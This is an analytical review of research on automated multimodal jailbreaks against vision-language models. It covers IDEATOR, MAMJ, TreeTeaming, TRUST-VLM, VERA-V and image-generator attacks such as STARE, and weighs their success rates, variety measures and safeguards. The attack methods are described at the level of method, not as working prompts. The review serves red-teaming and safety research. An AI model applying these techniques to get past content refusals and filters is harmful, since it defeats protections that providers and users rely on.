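Most filters for image generators check the prompt before generation or the picture afterwards, but a few newer ones check the partly denoised image. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a small classifier on the noise that Stable Diffusion v1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50. It distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones with 92% average accuracy. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, built a detector that works across different generators. At step 20 of 50, its accuracy ranged from 74 to 91% on nine generators, and it improved at later steps as the picture became clearer.

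If the phases that Mao and colleagues describe are real, one early check is not enough. Steps 5 and 20 of 50 both come before the second half of the process, where STARE's late updates had their effect. By the time of a late check, the subject of the picture is settled and it is too late for a small correction, so a safeguard that steers the picture would have to act in both phases.

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) trains such a safeguard, which works almost like RedDiffuser in reverse. Every few steps, the safeguard estimates what the finished picture will look like and how unsafe it will be. A small policy then decides how strongly to push the image away from unsafe content, while the generator's own weights stay fixed. The policy earns a reward at each of these steps if the estimated risk falls, and a final reward if the picture is safe, attractive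 and true to its description. The intermediate rewards show which steps helped, which a single final score cannot. Han and Lee give more weight to safety in the later steps. STARE's results are a reason not to make the early weights too small, since removing the early updates lowered the overall rate slightly more than removing the late ones (7.5 points against 6.2).

As they stand, these safeguards would do little against STARE or RedDiffuser. All three look for pictures that are unsafe in themselves, but here the harm is in the VLM's reply, and the picture may look acceptable. A detector would need to be trained to recognize whether a picture makes a VLM's continuation more toxic. The attacker also runs the generator on their own machine and can leave out any safeguard. The company that runs the VLM sees only the finished picture, so it can't inspect the denoising steps. Phase-specific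 checks make most sense for companies that host an image generator, especially if they let customers fine-tune it.

### Variety

Neither paper measures variety. Both report toxicity and CLIPScore. Wang and Ma also report how often pictures pass the filters, and Mao and colleagues also report refusals. Neither reward includes an entropy bonus or a novelty term. STARE adds random noise to the text embeddings so that its attempts differ, but it does not reward the editor or the generator for keeping them different.

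Both systems get some variety from their data because each sentence needs its own picture, so neither can collapse as far as an attacker that writes its own prompts, which can end up repeating a single one. But the pictures could still become alike in style or mood. In one *Flow-GRPO* experiment, a generator trained on human preferences without a KL penalty converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. Its image-quality scores did not fall, so the collapse could not be detected from them. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses the same problem. RedDiffuser seems more exposed to it than STARE because it has no KL penalty.

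Success on held-out sentences doesn't rule this out, because a generator that had learned to make every scene slightly more menacing would also do well on them. In that case, a developer would have one weakness to fix instead of hundreds. The researchers could check by comparing embeddings of pictures drawn for the same sentence before and after training, as Tava did for text prompts.

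## IDEATOR and MAMJ: a prompted attacker and a trained one

RedDiffuser and STARE train the image generator, whereas IDEATOR and MAMJ leave it unchanged and focus on the attacker VLM that writes its prompts. For each harmful goal, the attacker writes a text prompt for the target and an image description for the generator. IDEATOR's attacker is not trained and improves each test case using only the target's replies. MAMJ first rewrites the attacker's general instructions and then trains its weights. With the same attacker model and generator, MAMJ succeeded on 82% of a benchmark's questions against GPT-4o and IDEATOR on 62%. Weight training seems to account for about two-thirds of that gap.

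### How IDEATOR revises a test case

*IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses MiniGPT-4 as both attacker and target. In the first round, the attacker receives only the goal. It writes a text and an image description, Stable Diffusion 3 draws the picture, and the target answers. In the next round, the attacker looks at the picture and the answer, writes a short analysis of what went wrong, and then writes a new text and description. The target has no memory of earlier rounds, so each test case has to work by itself.

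The search has two settings. Breadth is the number of series, each of which starts afresh, and depth is the number of rounds in each series. The main experiment used a breadth of seven and a depth of three, which allowed up to 21 test cases per goal. People reviewed the answers and counted an answer as harmful if it was relevant to the goal and could be acted on. IDEATOR succeeded on 94 of 100 goals, with an average of 5.34 queries per success. MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since 35% of the goals succeeded with no attack.

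| Success rate | 1 series | 3 series | 5 series | 7 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 45% | 64% | 78% | 85% |
| 2 rounds | 55% | 76% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 rounds | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

A single attempt succeeded only ten percentage points more often than no attack, so most of the 94% success rate comes from repeated attempts. The table also suggests that using the target's replies helped little more than simply trying again. One test case revised twice succeeded on 68 goals and three fresh attempts succeeded on 64, a difference that could easily be chance. Seven fresh attempts (85%) did better than nine attempts in three series of three (80%). A stronger attacker than MiniGPT-4 might make better use of the replies.

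The supplement to *IDEATOR* argues that combining different kinds of attack raises the success rate. If each kind succeeds independently, the combined rate is 1 − Π(1 − ASRᵢ), where ASRᵢ is the success rate of the i-th kind. But the attempts in the table are far from independent, because attempts on some goals fail repeatedly. Seven independent attempts with a 45% chance each would succeed on 1 − 0.55⁷, or 98.5%, of the goals, whereas the actual figure was 85%.

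Repeated attempts also complicate the comparison with other attacks. The best white-box attack matched IDEATOR's 94%, and a black-box attack that pairs each question with a related picture reached 66%. Wang and colleagues do not say how many attempts these attacks had. If they had one attempt per goal, the comparable figure for IDEATOR is 45%.

Pictures and text contributed about equally. The pictures alone succeeded on 85% of the goals, the texts alone on 86%, and the two together on 94%. The texts drew more refusals on crime-related goals, while the pictures were less effective at eliciting hate speech or content about self-harm.

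### Transfer and the benchmark

Wang and colleagues then tried the test cases they had made against MiniGPT-4 on three other open models. The success rate was 82% on LLaVA, 88% on InstructBLIP and 75% on Chameleon, compared with 7%, 12% and 16% without an attack. These increases are more impressive than the one on MiniGPT-4, though it is unclear whether each model received one saved test case per goal or all of them.

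IDEATOR also produced a benchmark, VLJailbreakBench, from 916 harmful requests on 12 topics. For the base set, MiniGPT-4 attacked LLaVA-1.5, and the researchers kept one successful test case per request. For the harder challenge set, two Gemini models attacked GPT-4o mini, and the researchers kept up to three successful cases per request, which gave 2,738 cases. A Gemini model judged the answers of 11 VLMs, six of which appear here.

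| Model | Base set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.0% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 14.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1% | 19.7% |

GPT-4o mini and the smaller Llama model tied on the base set, but GPT-4o mini did 22 points worse on the challenge set, probably because that set consists of test cases chosen for succeeding against GPT-4o mini. Choosing cases this way makes the model used to select them look weaker than other models.

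GPT-4o mini's 72% is also surprisingly low, since a retest should have given nearly 100% if every test case in the set had already worked on it once. More than a quarter of the successes did not repeat, perhaps because the model's answers vary, the judge differed or OpenAI had updated the model. If an attack stops at its first success, its success rate will overstate how reliably its test cases work.

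Some newer models still do badly on this benchmark. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) included it in the tests for *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*. In the web version of the report, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers about 60% of the time. GPT-5.2 answered safely 97% of the time across all the adversarial tests, including this one.

### MAMJ's first stage: revising the instructions

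IDEATOR starts from the same hand-written instructions for every goal, so nothing it learns from one goal helps with the next. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta-Adaptive Multimodal Jailbreaking (MAMJ) to address this. The attacker is Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and the image generator is Z-Image. GPT-4o is both the target during training and the judge, which scores answers from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as a success.

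The first stage leaves the attacker's weights alone and repeats these steps:

1. The attacker tries three goals under the current instructions.
2. A second language model, the critic, examines each failure separately and suggests a cause.
3. The same model in another role reads all the critiques together with the instructions and writes a revised set.
4. The attacker tries the same three goals under the revised set, which goes forward only if it succeeds on more of them.
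5. A revised set that passes is tested on 26 fixed questions, two from each of 13 scenarios, and joins an archive along with its results.

Testing on three goals is a noisy way to filter new instructions. If the old and new instructions are equally good and each succeeds half the time, independently, the new set will still score higher in about one comparison out of three. The 26 questions give a better measurement before the final choice.

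This stage can learn from critiques even when every attempt fails, whereas GRPO learns nothing in that case. Examining each failure separately produced instructions that reached 68.7% on GPT-4o, compared with 62.8% when one model read all the failures in a single pass and 56.4% when it revised the instructions after each failure.

### Why the archive preserves variety

The search has to choose which archived instructions to revise next. Always choosing the set with the best average would soon concentrate the search on one approach. MAMJ instead gives each set θ a weight w(θ), the number of test questions on which no other archived set did better, and chooses it with probability

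P(θ) = w(θ) / Σ w

where the sum covers the whole archive. Suppose there are two sets and four questions, and 1 marks a success.

| Set | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average | Chance of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 75% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 25% |

B stays in the archive because it solves a question that A cannot, and a revision of B may keep that ability while gaining others. A search that followed the average would never return to B. The archive stays varied without a novelty reward because the questions differ and no single approach solves them all. Rewording can earn a novelty reward, but a set of instructions is kept in the archive for the questions it solves.

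The rule comes from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a method for improving the instructions given to ordinary AI systems. On four tasks, such as answering questions from several documents, the rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best set of instructions and 5.1 for keeping the four best sets. Agrawal and colleagues observed that a search that revises only the best set can use all its attempts trying to improve one early success. Cui and colleagues did not run this comparison, so the rule's value for finding attacks is plausible but untested.

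MAMJ's version is also looser than the original. GEPA removes a set if another scores at least as well on every question and better on at least one. Cui and colleagues describe no such step. They also score this stage as pass or fail, so when no set solves a question, all of them tie for best at zero. Under the rule as printed, every set gets credit for that tie, so even one that solves nothing has some chance of being revised.

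Each run had a budget of 156 attempts, enough for 13 revisions of the instructions. Only two passed the filter, so the archive held three sets, including the original. Results varied noticeably between runs, so Cui and colleagues ran the whole search seven times and kept the best set. These restarts may have added more variety than the archive did.

Only the set with the highest average goes on to the second stage. In the example, that is A, so what B contains about the fourth question is lost unless a revision has combined the two sets. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), which covers language model training in general, instead carries several archived prompts into reinforcement learning so that the model can use their different strengths.

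### MAMJ's second stage: training the weights

With the instructions fixed, Cui and colleagues trained the attacker with GRPO, using four attempts at each goal. The judge's score s is converted to a reward of (s − 1)/4, so an answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 0.5 even though it counts as a failure. This lets the attacker learn from near misses. An attempt with a missing part gets a reward of zero.

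Training covered 60 updates of 32 goals each, or 7,680 attempts, and took about 12 hours on 48 processors. Comparing each attempt only with others at the same goal worked better (82.0%) than pooling all 32 goals (76.8%), which rewards the attacker for drawing easy goals.

MAMJ's attacker is a VLM, but unlike IDEATOR's, it works from text alone, so it can't notice when the generator has drawn something other than what was requested. Cui and colleagues did not train the generator because they read through failed attempts and found that most were refusals by the target rather than bad pictures. They acknowledge that they ran no experiment to check this. STARE's results suggest that training the generator can matter a lot, at least for toxic continuation.

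### Which stage does more

The most useful experiment in the paper switches each stage off in turn. The rates are averages over three runs against GPT-4o.

| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, original weights | 35.4% |
| Original instructions, trained weights | 63.2% |
| Revised instructions, original weights | 68.7% |
| Revised instructions, trained weights | 82.0% |

Revising the instructions alone gained 33.3 points, and training the weights alone gained 27.8. Doing both gained 46.6, well short of the sum, so the two stages evidently produce some of the same improvements. Training the weights after revising the instructions added 13.3 points.

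Revision also took fewer attempts. Its seven runs used 1,092 in total, about a seventh of the number used for weight training. Agrawal and colleagues likewise found that revising instructions beat GRPO on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. A tester who can make only a limited number of queries should probably begin by revising the instructions.

### Results on MM-SafetyBench

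Cui and colleagues tested MAMJ on MM-SafetyBench, a set of 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, and reran several earlier attacks with the same attacker model and generator. One was VisCo, from *Visual Contextual Attack* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). VisCo makes the picture an essential part of the request and relies on fixed, hand-written instructions.

| Attack | Rounds | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Seed 2.0 |
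|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 1 | 14.4% | 14.4% | 22.5% |
| VisCo | 4 | 54.2% | 48.0% | 55.8% |
| IDEATOR | 3 | 61.9% | 56.7% | 62.9% |
| MAMJ | 2 | 82.0% | 79.3% | 83.0% |

The abstract and results table of the MAMJ paper give different figures. The abstract has 81.0% for GPT-4o, 78.9% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 82.3% for Seed 2.0, a ByteDance model, while the table has 82.02%, 79.29% and 83.04%. Averaging the rates for the separate scenarios gives the table's figures, so the abstract's figures probably come from an earlier draft. The abstract also gives a lead of up to 24.1 points over the best earlier attack, but the largest lead in the table is 22.6.

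The FigStep results are a more serious problem, because they are identical for GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in all 13 scenarios. Such an exact match is unlikely, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The Gemini row is more likely to be wrong, because the other three single-round attacks never succeeded on Gemini for political lobbying, while FigStep is reported to have succeeded 34% of the time. The duplication doesn't affect the comparison between MAMJ and IDEATOR.

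That comparison is fair in that both attacks use the same models and MAMJ has fewer rounds, but IDEATOR was at a disadvantage because it apparently ran as a single series of three rounds. Running several series raised its rate on MiniGPT-4 from 68 to 94%, and might close much of the gap here, though it would take more queries.

VisCo's results show how much such choices matter. Miao and colleagues reported a rate of 85.0% on GPT-4o, higher than MAMJ's and far above the 54.2% in the rerun. Cui and colleagues say they follow VisCo in counting a score of 4 or more as a success, but Miao and colleagues counted only a 5, so the scoring rule can't explain their higher rate. Miao and colleagues also used a Gemini model as the attacker, redrew some of the pictures and allowed five attempts per question. In a smaller test on 50 questions, VisCo's rate on GPT-4o was 50% with one attempt and 76% with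 five.

MAMJ's lead over IDEATOR on GPT-4o is also uneven. MAMJ had 339 more successes, 179 of them in four scenarios that make up a third of the questions: legal advice, financial advice, health advice and government decisions. On government decisions, IDEATOR succeeded 27% of the time and MAMJ 85%. Without these four scenarios, MAMJ's lead shrinks from 20 points to 14 (88% against 74%). On illegal activity, IDEATOR did slightly better (90% against 88%).

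GPT-4o was the target, the judge and the source of the training reward, so the attacker may have learned to score well with that one judge. To check, Cui and colleagues had Seed 2.0 score the same answers. MAMJ's success rate fell only to 81.1%, and IDEATOR's to 61.3%. The two judges applied the same scoring guide, so they could still share errors that only human ratings would reveal. Four defences each lowered MAMJ's success rate, but it remained higher than those of IDEATOR and VisCo.

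Cui and colleagues did not test MAMJ's texts without the pictures or with ordinary pictures. The attacker never sees a picture, so it may have learned mainly to write better text. If so, the 82% would reflect a weakness in GPT-4o's handling of language more than of images.

### What transfers, and what it costs

Cui and colleagues trained MAMJ only against GPT-4o, so its success rates on Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Seed 2.0 show that what it learned carries over to other companies' models. Wang and colleagues tested IDEATOR's transfer by moving finished test cases to new models, whereas MAMJ's attacker writes new ones for each target and can revise them once. Some of MAMJ's success on a new model therefore comes from adapting to that model. Running the untrained attacker on Gemini and Seed would show how much, but the paper reports that attacker's results only on GPT-4o.

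MAMJ also transferred to SafeBench, where it reached 87.8% against GPT-4o on 500 goals, compared with 79.0% for IDEATOR and 77.0% for VisCo. Its lead over IDEATOR was 8.8 points, compared with 20.2 on MM-SafetyBench. There was less room for improvement on SafeBench, but MAMJ also removed a smaller share of IDEATOR's failures, 42% instead of 53%. Part of the larger lead on MM-SafetyBench may come from training on goals written in that benchmark's style. Cui and colleagues removed training goals that closely matched a test question, but their filter compared shared words, so a thoroughly reworded question would have passed.

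Because MAMJ has to be trained first, it uses less computation than IDEATOR only over many questions. Cui and colleagues estimate that generating images takes about 97% of the computation, and MAMJ generates two per question where IDEATOR generates three. This saving makes up for the computation used in training after roughly 8,900 questions. For one pass through MM-SafetyBench against a single model, MAMJ would need about 2.4 times as much computation as IDEATOR.

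Neither paper measures the variety of its attacks. IDEATOR gets some variety from starting several series from scratch, and Wang and colleagues show a range of example pictures. MAMJ's second stage has a weak KL penalty but no entropy bonus or novelty reward, and the attacker's entropy fell steadily during training. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign of stable convergence, but entropy would also fall if the attacker were settling on a few approaches that work, as Tava's attacker did.

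## TreeTeaming: variety from a tree of strategies

MAMJ keeps an archive of instructions so that its search doesn't settle on one approach, then trains an attacker with the best set. TreeTeaming, by Li and colleagues, searches without changing any model's weights. A language model keeps a tree of the strategies it has tried, improves the promising ones and invents others that differ from them. Each strategy is a general method of attack, described in about a hundred words so that another model can apply it to any harmful question. TreeTeaming succeeded on 87.6% of 500 questions against GPT-4o and 61.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and averaged 89.5% over 12 VLMs. Varied search therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning, although it is less clear how many different weaknesses this search found.

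### The rule for refining or adding a strategy

The tree has the goal of getting unsafe answers at the top, broad categories of attack below it, and concrete strategies below each category. The orchestrator, a language model (Qwen2.5-72B), starts from one example and writes one to three categories, with three to six strategies in total.

A second language model, the actuator, combines a strategy with a harmful question to produce a text and a picture. It can call an image generator and several editing tools. When a test case fails, another model classifies the failure and the actuator revises the case, making up to five attempts per question.

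The orchestrator tests each strategy on 50 randomly chosen questions. In each round, it then either refines one strategy or adds one. It refines the most successful strategy whose success rate is above a threshold and which it has refined fewer than two times. If no strategy qualifies, it adds a new one. The threshold is

τ = max{ τ₀ · (1 − N/N_max), τ_min }

where N is the number of strategies so far, N_max is the maximum number, τ₀ sets the starting level and τ_min is a floor. Li and colleagues use τ₀ = 0.4, τ_min = 0.1 and N_max = 15.

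| Strategies so far | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 32% | 24% | 16% | 10.7% | 10% |

Suppose the tree has six strategies. The best succeeds 45% of the time but has used up its two refinements, the second best succeeds 30% of the time and has one left, and the third succeeds 20% of the time and has two left. The other three never succeed. The threshold is 24%, so the orchestrator refines the second. If that doesn't help, no strategy qualifies, and the orchestrator adds a seventh. The threshold falls to 21.3%, still too high for the third strategy. With an eighth strategy it falls to 18.7%, and the third qualifies. The rule is strict early on, when there is room for new strategies, and later allows weaker ones to be refined.

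A sample of 50 questions makes this choice fairly noisy. A strategy with a true success rate of 20% would still score above 24% in nearly one test out of five. A refined strategy also replaces the original, and the paper describes no check that it is better. MAMJ, by contrast, keeps revised instructions only if they pass a test. The exact threshold, τ₀, mattered little, though. When Li and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 0.8 on three models, no model's success rate changed by more than 4.2 percentage points.

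To add a strategy, the orchestrator reads the whole tree, including the success rates and typical failures, and, as instructed, looks for something the tree lacks. This instruction serves the same purpose as a novelty reward, but it relies on the language model's judgment of what is different instead of a measured distance.

### How much the strategies contribute

TreeTeaming had the highest success rate on 11 of the 12 models. The exception was GPT-4o, where MML, an earlier attack with one fixed strategy, reached 97.8%. MML never succeeded on LLaVA-1.5 or DeepSeek-VL, because it depends on visual skills that weaker models lack. TreeTeaming reached 100% and 98.6% on those two, so its variety may help mainly because some strategy works on almost any model.

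TreeTeaming's rate on GPT-4o rises to 90.9% without the legal, financial and health questions, so the result does not depend on the milder topics that raised Arondight's average. A second judge gave similar overall rates, 89.8% for GPT-4o and 61.4% for Claude.

The number of attempts matters more. The paper doesn't say whether a question counts as a success when any of the 15 strategies works or whether the reported rate is that of the best strategy. The first reading seems more likely, and it would allow up to 75 test cases per question. If each case succeeded independently with the same probability, 2.7% would be enough to reach 87.6%. Direct questions succeeded on GPT-4o only 0.2% of the time, so repeating them 75 times independently would reach only about 15%.

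Li and colleagues also varied the number of strategies and the number of attempts separately, which helps to show what each contributed.

| Search | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 strategy, 5 attempts | 59.2% | 55.6% | 36.8% |
| 15 strategies, 1 attempt | 62.4% | 52.2% | 38.2% |
| 15 strategies, 5 attempts | 98.0% | 92.0% | 78.8% |

Fifteen strategies with one attempt each did about as well as one strategy with five attempts, and combining the two did far better than either. Using varied strategies clearly helps, and so does revising failed cases.

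The model that carries out the strategies also seems to matter more than the model that invents them. On the largest Qwen3-VL model, using the stronger Qwen3-Max as the actuator raised the success rate from 76.4% to 85.2%, while using it as the orchestrator raised it only to 80.6%. On Claude, neither change added as much as one percentage point.

To test the tree, Li and colleagues replaced it with a flat list. The orchestrator still saw every earlier strategy when it wrote a new one, but without the categories. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 87.6% to 71.8%, a difference of 79 questions. It fell by only 4.2 points on Gemma 3 and 1.6 on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, perhaps because almost any set of strategies works on those models. Li and colleagues argue that the categories make new strategies more distinct, while additions to a flat list tend to be small variations on existing ones. This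 is plausible, but they don't report repeated runs, so some of the gap on GPT-4o could be due to chance.

### Variety of samples and variety of strategies

Variety of samples is easy to confuse with variety of strategies. The first is how much the finished texts and pictures differ from each other, and the second is how much the methods behind them differ.

TRUST-VLM uses a single strategy, but its texts were slightly more varied than those TreeTeaming produced with 15, as measured by overlap in wording. TRUST-VLM's texts scored 0.88 and TreeTeaming's scored 0.83, where 1 means no overlap. TreeTeaming's pictures were more varied, at 0.64 against 0.50.

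To measure the variety of strategies, Li and colleagues join each strategy's name to a prompt generated with it and embed the result with CLIP, a model that places text and images in the same space. They then compute two scores that *STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced for text-only attacks. The first is the average cosine distance from each strategy to its k nearest neighbours. The second is the entropy of those distances after they are scaled to sum to 1.

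TreeTeaming compares its strategies with a pool of 15 earlier methods, counting each method as one strategy. The table gives the average distance for sets of five, ten and fifteen strategies.

| Source of strategies | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of earlier methods | 0.215 | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| TreeTeaming on GPT-4o | 0.205 | 0.268 | 0.275 |
| TreeTeaming on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.238 | 0.273 | 0.279 |
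| TreeTeaming on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.252 | 0.279 | 0.282 |

With 15 strategies, TreeTeaming leads the pool of hand-designed methods by 5 to 7%. With five, the pool leads the strategies found on GPT-4o, though these figures are averages over only five random draws and the difference could be luck. TreeTeaming's advantage grows with the number of strategies for GPT-4o but shrinks from 17% to 7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so Li and colleagues' claim that it grows is true only for GPT-4o. Still, the search started from one example and matched the spread of 15 methods designed by researchers, which is impressive.

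The distance score has a weakness too, because it can miss near-duplicate strategies. Li and colleagues set k to one less than the number of strategies, so every other strategy counts as a neighbour and the score is roughly the average distance between all pairs. Suppose a tree has two pairs of near-duplicate strategies, with a distance of 0.02 within each pair and 0.40 between them. The average distance from each strategy to the others is (0.02 + 0.40 + 0.40)/3 = 0.27, about the same as TreeTeaming's score on GPT-4o, although the tree contains only two ideas. With k = 1, the score would be 0.02, which would reveal the duplication.

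The entropy score is even less informative because it measures how equal the distances are, not how large. Five strategies that are all 0.02 apart get the same entropy as five that are all 0.50 apart. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments with *STAR*, the average distance between strategies was 0.093 for a simply prompted model and 0.380 for STAR, but the entropies were nearly the same (2.293 and 2.301).

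Some of TreeTeaming's entropy values are also higher than should be possible. The entropy of n shares cannot exceed ln n, which is 1.609 for five strategies and 2.708 for fifteen, but the values for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are 1.642 and 2.723. Li and colleagues must have used a different formula, which they do not give. With the flat list, entropy fell from 2.705 to 2.538 on GPT-4o, and they report no other measure of variety for it. The drop in success is therefore better evidence for the tree than the drop in variety.

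### Distances and weaknesses

Different strategies, like differently worded prompts, can exploit the same weakness, and no measure of distance between their descriptions would show this. Song and colleagues' results suggest that the embeddings may also depend more on the subject of the sample prompt than on the strategy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings leave out the pictures. To partly address this limitation, they plot embeddings of text and picture together and find that samples from the same strategy form clusters. The strategies therefore produce recognisably different samples, but samples in different clusters could still exploit the same fault.

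*STAR* gives some reason to doubt that greater distance between strategies means an attacker has found more weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of starting strategies from 20 to 100, the average distance between STAR's new strategies nearly tripled, but the success rate on Llama 2 stayed between 76 and 79%. This isn't conclusive, since an attacker could find more weaknesses without succeeding on more questions.

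*Auto-RT* (2025), a system for attacking text models, uses a more direct measure. It adds defences based on the strategies from a first round and then measures how often further attacks succeed. New attacks that fail probably relied on the weaknesses that the defences had just covered, while those that succeed exploit others. He and colleagues similarly trained a model on one set of attacks and tried others against it.

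TreeTeaming's closest equivalent is a test with AdaShield, a defence that warns the target to check the picture for signs of harm. TreeTeaming's success rate on GPT-4o fell by 12.2 points, to 75.4%, while MML's fell by 44.2 points, to 53.6%. Evidently, TreeTeaming's attacks did not all depend on a weakness that one warning could fix. But the warning was general rather than built from TreeTeaming's own strategies, so the test can't show how many separate weaknesses remained.

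The transfer results suggest that many of the weaknesses are common to several models. With strategies found on DeepSeek-VL, a much weaker target, the actuator succeeded on 81.6% of questions against GPT-4o. Strategies found on GPT-4o itself did six points better, so searching on that model added little. Finished test cases from DeepSeek-VL succeeded against GPT-4o 18.8% of the time. Li and colleagues take the gap between 81.6% and 18.8% as evidence that strategies transfer much better than samples, but the comparison favours strategies because the actuator wrote new cases for GPT-4o and could revise them after each failure. Reusing a tree also cut the average time for testing a model from 11.8 hours to 6.8.

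The variety scores also depend on each test case following its strategy, which a separate model checks. In a sample of 200 cases, a human annotator found 27 that did not, 15 of which the checker had approved. Those 15 made up only 8% of the cases it approved. Removing the checker lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 78.8%, since cases that did not follow their strategy rarely succeeded.

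In another experiment, a small, irrelevant change to the image raised an existing attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 3.4% to 87.5%. On a benchmark of the original images, GPT-4o would have appeared almost completely safe from that attack. A low rate on fixed images shows only that a model handles those images, which its developers may have seen or trained it on. To test for the underlying weakness, a benchmark needs several versions of each image, including some made after the model's release.

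### TRUST-VLM: revision within one strategy

TRUST-VLM, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, uses one strategy and focuses on revising individual cases. In each round, a language model chooses a specific harmful activity, writes a text about it and describes a matching picture, which an image generator then produces. If the target's answer is safe, a classifier identifies the kind of failure, such as a refusal or an answer that is too vague. The language model then revises the case by following a fixed instruction for that kind of failure. The activity stays the same for up to 50 revisions, and the method doesn't train any model.

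TRUST-VLM succeeded in 95% of rounds against LLaVA-1.5 and 82% against GPT-4o. Successful cases needed fewer than seven revisions on average, and on LLaVA most of the improvement came within the first ten. These results fit TreeTeaming's finding that revision helps about as much as a wider choice of strategies.

The two systems' similar rates on GPT-4o are hard to compare because TRUST-VLM's attacker chooses its own activities and can pick ones the target handles badly, while TreeTeaming has to work through a fixed list of questions. Li and colleagues also cite some of their rivals' results incorrectly, so their comparison should be read with care.

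Chen and colleagues got more variety just by adding examples to the attacker's prompt. With one example, the variety score was 0.71 for texts and 0.39 for images. With eight, the scores rose to 0.88 and 0.50, and the success rate on LLaVA fell only from 97% to 95%. Adding examples takes much less computation than training with a novelty reward, but it varies the samples without changing the strategy.

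### VERA-V: a distribution over image-text pairs

Liao, Lochab and Zhang (2026), in *VERA-V*, do use reinforcement learning, with the aim of learning a whole distribution of attacks instead of a single best one. Let x be a pair made up of a text and a description of a picture. P(x) is the probability that an ordinary language model would write this pair, and L(x) is the probability that it draws a harmful answer. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of successful pairs is

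p(x | harmful) ∝ L(x) · P(x)

The attacker's own distribution q should come as close to this as possible, which leads to the objective

maximise E[ log L(x) + log P(x) − log q(x) ]

The first term rewards success, the second rewards plausible pairs and the third is an entropy bonus. A judge's score replaces L(x) because the target is a black box.

The last two terms sum to the negative of KL(q ‖ P), so the objective is the standard one for red teaming, with log L(x) as the reward and a β of 1. Suppose two pairs are equally plausible and succeed 80% and 20% of the time. Under the distribution given by Bayes' rule, the attacker writes the first pair 80% of the time and the second 20%, so it still uses the weaker attack. Liao and colleagues set β to 0.4 in their experiments, which favours the more successful attack more strongly. If the reward is the logarithm of the judge's score, the best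 attacker would then write the first pair 32 times as often as the second.

VERA-V trains a small attacker, Vicuna-7B, separately for each harmful request. It updates the attacker up to five times, using eight pairs each time, and stops at the first success. On 200 requests from HarmBench, VERA-V succeeded 67.8% of the time against GPT-4o, averaged over two judges. The best of three earlier attacks reached 14.0%, but none of them learned from the target's answers.

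A more informative test used 50 requests against GPT-4o mini. An attacker with fixed weights succeeded on 8% of them, given at least as many attempts as the trained attacker, which succeeded on 66%. This comparison with plain repetition, which was missing for Arondight and RedDiffuser, shows that training can help a great deal. But the untrained attacker received no feedback on its failures, whereas the attackers in TreeTeaming and TRUST-VLM do, and those attackers are also about ten times as large. The test therefore doesn't show whether training a small model works better than giving a larger one feedback on its failures and having it revise its attacks.

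The KL term seems to help success as well as variety. On 50 requests against Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate was 80% with β at 0.4 and 62% without the term. Liao and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker settling on a few high-scoring prompts, though they don't report how varied its prompts were in that test. With the term, prompts for the same request had a SelfBLEU of about 0.44, or a variety of 0.56 on the scale used for TreeTeaming's texts. A score below TreeTeaming's 0.83 is expected, since prompts about one request share a subject. VERA-V also builds every final picture by the same procedure, so its distribution covers many versions of what would be a single strategy in TreeTeaming.

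## PolyJailbreak: why pictures weaken refusals

In the first half of *PolyJailbreak*, Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why pictures can help get past refusals. The first is that training a language model to use pictures can weaken the refusals it learned from text, even when the input has no picture. The second is that a picture in the input makes harmful and harmless requests look more alike inside the model. Other studies support the first reason well. The second fits LLaVA and similar older models, but some newer models refuse more when a request comes with a picture.

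### Retraining or freezing the language model

LLaVA's developers added vision by retraining the language model to use the image vectors in its input. Some of the weights they changed may also have helped the model refuse harmful requests, and it uses the changed weights for every request, with or without a picture.

The alternative is to freeze the language model and add new parts around it. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, this model combines the text-only Llama 3.1 with a separately trained adapter made of cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, the vector h for a token provides a query Q, and the picture provides keys K and values V:

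h′ = h + softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The softmax turns the matches between the query and the keys into weights that sum to 1, and d is the dimension of the query vector. The layer therefore adds a weighted average of the picture's values to h. Without a picture, V is zero, so h′ = h. If the original weights are also unchanged, the model computes what it did before it had vision, so its refusals stay the same.

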